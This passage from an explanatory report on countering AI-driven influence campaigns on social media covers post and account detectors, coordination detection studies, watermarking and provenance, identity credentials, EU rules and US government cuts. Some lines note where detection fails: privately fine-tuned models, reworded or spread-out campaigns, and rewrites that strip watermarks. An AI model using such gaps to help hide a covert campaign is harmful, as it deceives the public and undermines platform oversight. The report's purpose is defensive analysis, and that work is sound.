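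A platform can also create false alarms through the way it uses a detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI. Errors add up across texts too. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human posts and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of a person's 500 posts is

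1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A platform should therefore look at what share of an account's posts the detector flags, and not act on a single one.

Social media posts are harder to identify as AI-generated than articles because they are short and informal. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts when their developers knew which model had generated them and had access to it. They did far worse when the attacker was assumed to have trained a model further and kept it private, as a well-resourced propagandist probably would. Correctly identifying a post as AI-generated also doesn't prove deception, since many people use AI to translate or polish opinions they sincerely hold.

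### Detecting accounts run by agents

An account provides more evidence than a single post. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines an account's profile, two text detectors' scores for its posts, and the sequence of its posts, replies and shares. To measure how regular that sequence is, the detector compresses it as a computer would compress a file. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, and people's behaviour tends to be more varied than that of automated accounts. The detector classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one dataset and 97.50% in another.

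Those figures probably overstate how well bot detection works. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that bot-detection tests often inflate performance by picking the human accounts at random, since a random user may post rarely and look nothing like a bot. The review recommends testing against people who post as often as bots do, and warns that detectors often fail when the bots' personas change. It also warns that if a detector wrongly flags members of a minority group and then learns from those decisions as if they were correct, it may suppress more of that group.

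### What false positives mean for enforcement

As with AI companies' filters, even a small error rate can mean that most of the accounts a detector flags are genuine. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents run 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the accounts run by people. It would flag 9,000 agent accounts and 19,800 genuine ones.

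| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Only 31% of the flagged accounts (9,000 of 28,800) are agents. Banning them all automatically would remove more than two people for every agent and still leave 1,000 agents active. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten flagged accounts to be agents.

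The platform could instead have staff review the flagged accounts. At five minutes each, this would take 2,400 hours, and a reviewer may not be able to tell an agent from a person either. A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates, the accounts flagged by both detectors would include 8,100 agents and 396 people. But two detectors that examine the same posts will often make the same mistakes.

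A flag is therefore better grounds for a mild, reversible measure than for a ban. The platform might slow the spread of an account's posts or ask its owner to pass a further check. It can also run the detector on a group of accounts that is more likely to include agents. If 30% of the accounts promoting a new hashtag were agents, the same detector would flag 270 agents and 14 people out of every 1,000 accounts, and 95% of its flags would be correct.

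### Detecting coordination

One way to detect an automated influence campaign is to look for accounts that act together. This approach is hard to test because researchers seldom know which real accounts are coordinated. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by planting AI-written campaigns about fictional events in a copy of real data from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which also published ordinary posts as cover.

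The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Type of campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 |
| Identical text | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same time | Simultaneous | 0.95–0.97 |
| Posts at the same time | Spread out | 0.42–0.54 |
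| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel per day | 1.00 |
| Similar meaning | One vague campaign post per channel per day | 0.87–0.94 |

Matching posts by meaning worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It should also work on agents that write very similar posts, as those in Orlando and colleagues' simulation did.

A platform could do little with the scores in the last row, even though they look respectable. On average, at most one of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Catching 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of genuine channels, compared with at most 0.3% for the busier campaigns.

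These errors were also politically uneven. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of genuine channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the percentages are rough. The error rates probably differed because channels that repeat the same sources resemble a coordinated campaign. A platform that banned channels based on these flags would punish some political communities much more than others, even if it didn't intend to.

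The planted channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts, so the study may not predict error rates on other platforms. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) used data on real operations, including Russia's Internet Research Agency, and reports an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of coordinated accounts found. If the two shares were equal, about one flag in eight would be wrong. But the Russian agency relied on human operators, so that part of the test is weak evidence about detecting agents.

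Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried something similar, and every detector failed, including the one that matched text by meaning. The simulated genuine channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaign didn't stand out. A platform that relied on such a test could reject a detector that works. Campaigns could also become harder to distinguish on real platforms if more people let AI write their posts.

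### Watermarks and provenance records

AI companies can watermark their models' output to make it easier to recognise. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method based on one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model often has several equally good options for the next word, and normally picks one using a random number. With watermarking, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it more often than chance would explain.

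Checking for a watermark requires a fairly long text. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 50% of the choices in ordinary text fit the key, compared with 60% in watermarked text. A watermarked post with 25 free choices would have about 15 that fit, but 21% of ordinary posts of that length would have at least as many. A watermarked article with 400 free choices would have about 240 that fit, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 ordinary articles of that length would have at least as many. Watermarks are therefore more promising for fake news sites than for tweets.

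Anthropic says light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, while a complete rewrite removes it. It cites tests in which watermarking did not measurably affect text quality, but gives no figures for how often its detector is right. The watermark contains nothing about the user, which protects privacy but means investigators can't use it to link multiple accounts to one operator.

Claude attaches a signed record of origin to images, using an industry standard called C2PA. Kovalchuk (2026) points out in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can break the record. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* adds that Anthropic's system doesn't cover audio or video, which Claude doesn't generate. A missing record doesn't prove that a person made the content, because it may have come from another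 company's model or an open-weight one.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could check whether a real person runs an account, rather than judge how its posts were written. Identity checks are the obvious method, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need anonymity to speak safely.

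Anonymous credentials could reduce this conflict. A trusted organisation checks a user once and issues a cryptographic token. Websites can then confirm that the token is genuine without learning who holds it. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites one such proposal, PACT, which Mozilla published in June 2026. Schroeder and colleagues also favour letting verified users post anonymously, with repeated checks against hijacking and perhaps a small subscription fee.

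No published trial appears to have measured how much these checks would reduce covert campaigns. They would raise the price of a fake account, but people could rent out their credentials. If the rent were $5 a month, a hypothetical figure, 1,000 verified accounts would cost $5,000 a month, which might deter a lone fraudster but not a government. The Chinese operation with 300 staff in one province could use its own employees' credentials. Verification also wouldn't stop real users from posting AI-written propaganda from their own accounts.

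### Warnings and fact-checks

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them, but they report no test of the shields. Wrongly labelling an account does less harm than wrongly banning it, but in the invented example above, more than two thirds of the labelled accounts would still belong to people. Swarm operators could also file false reports to get their opponents labelled. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest "pre-bunking", which means teaching people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it.

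A label that says only "AI" might do little to make a message less persuasive, since people in the studies Tomaino describes argued back less when they knew they were dealing with an AI. A warning that someone is secretly running many accounts gives readers a better reason for distrust.

Fact-checks can correct false claims, and Schroeder and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers are remarkably accurate and consistent. But checking takes time, and it can't disprove an opinion that 1,000 fake accounts pretend to share.

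### Audits, an observatory and less money for manipulators

Since platforms can profit from fake activity, Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to require constant monitoring with public audits. Platforms that refused could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. An AI Influence Observatory, made up of universities, NGOs and international bodies, would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports. This could help with campaigns spread across several companies, like the Kenyan one.

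They also want to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These rules would hurt businesses like the Istanbul company that sold artificial views in Malaysia, but would matter much less to a government that funds propaganda from its own budget. Detection errors could also cost genuine creators their income.

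An observatory needs data about users, so Schroeder and colleagues would limit it to narrow, privacy-preserving inputs. They also worry that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. Domestic politicians, who are often major sources of misleading content, may not want effective rules. Large platforms can also afford constant monitoring and audits more easily than small forums can.

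They also propose letting clearly labelled defensive agents answer propaganda, but call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use it to drown out critics. They would allow it only under independent oversight and only where investigators had verified an influence campaign.

### The EU's rules

The EU has required AI labelling since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's transparency rules took effect. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Those who publish deepfakes must label them visibly. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the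 rules also cover American companies whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label too, but Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes an exception for text that has had substantive human review and for which a person takes editorial responsibility. A state newsroom whose editors approve each AI-written article might therefore need no label, however slanted the article is. Covert operators are unlikely to label anything voluntarily. Kovalchuk adds that the Act can't directly deter foreign states and can do almost nothing in practice about someone running a modified open-weight model privately. The Act mainly affects such actors by constraining the commercial tools and platforms they use.

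The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated accounts. These services must also undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. The Act already requires part of what Schroeder and colleagues propose, but it largely lets platforms decide how to find and handle a swarm.

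### What happened to the US government's units

In February 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information with state officials and social media companies. According to the order, quoted in Michigan Public (2025), the aim was to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end risks of "further weaponization".

The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how the US government cut back its work against foreign influence campaigns. The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda. The cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. In August 2025, the Director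 of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, whose duties later went to several other offices. The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking such campaigns.

Officials dispute that they have abandoned the work. The FBI told ProPublica that it "remains committed to detecting and countering foreign influence efforts". The Department of Homeland Security defended the changes at CISA by accusing the agency of "electioneering" instead of protecting infrastructure. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*).

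That order didn't restore the lost links with states and companies. Three weeks before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said federal cooperation with both was weakening. Nobody knows how many campaigns the closed units would have caught. But intelligence agencies have sources that platforms lack, such as intercepted messages, and their tips can let a platform start with a short list of suspects instead of a million accounts. Without those tips, AI and social media companies must do more of the detection themselves. The Brennan Center says these companies can limit some of the damage "should they choose".
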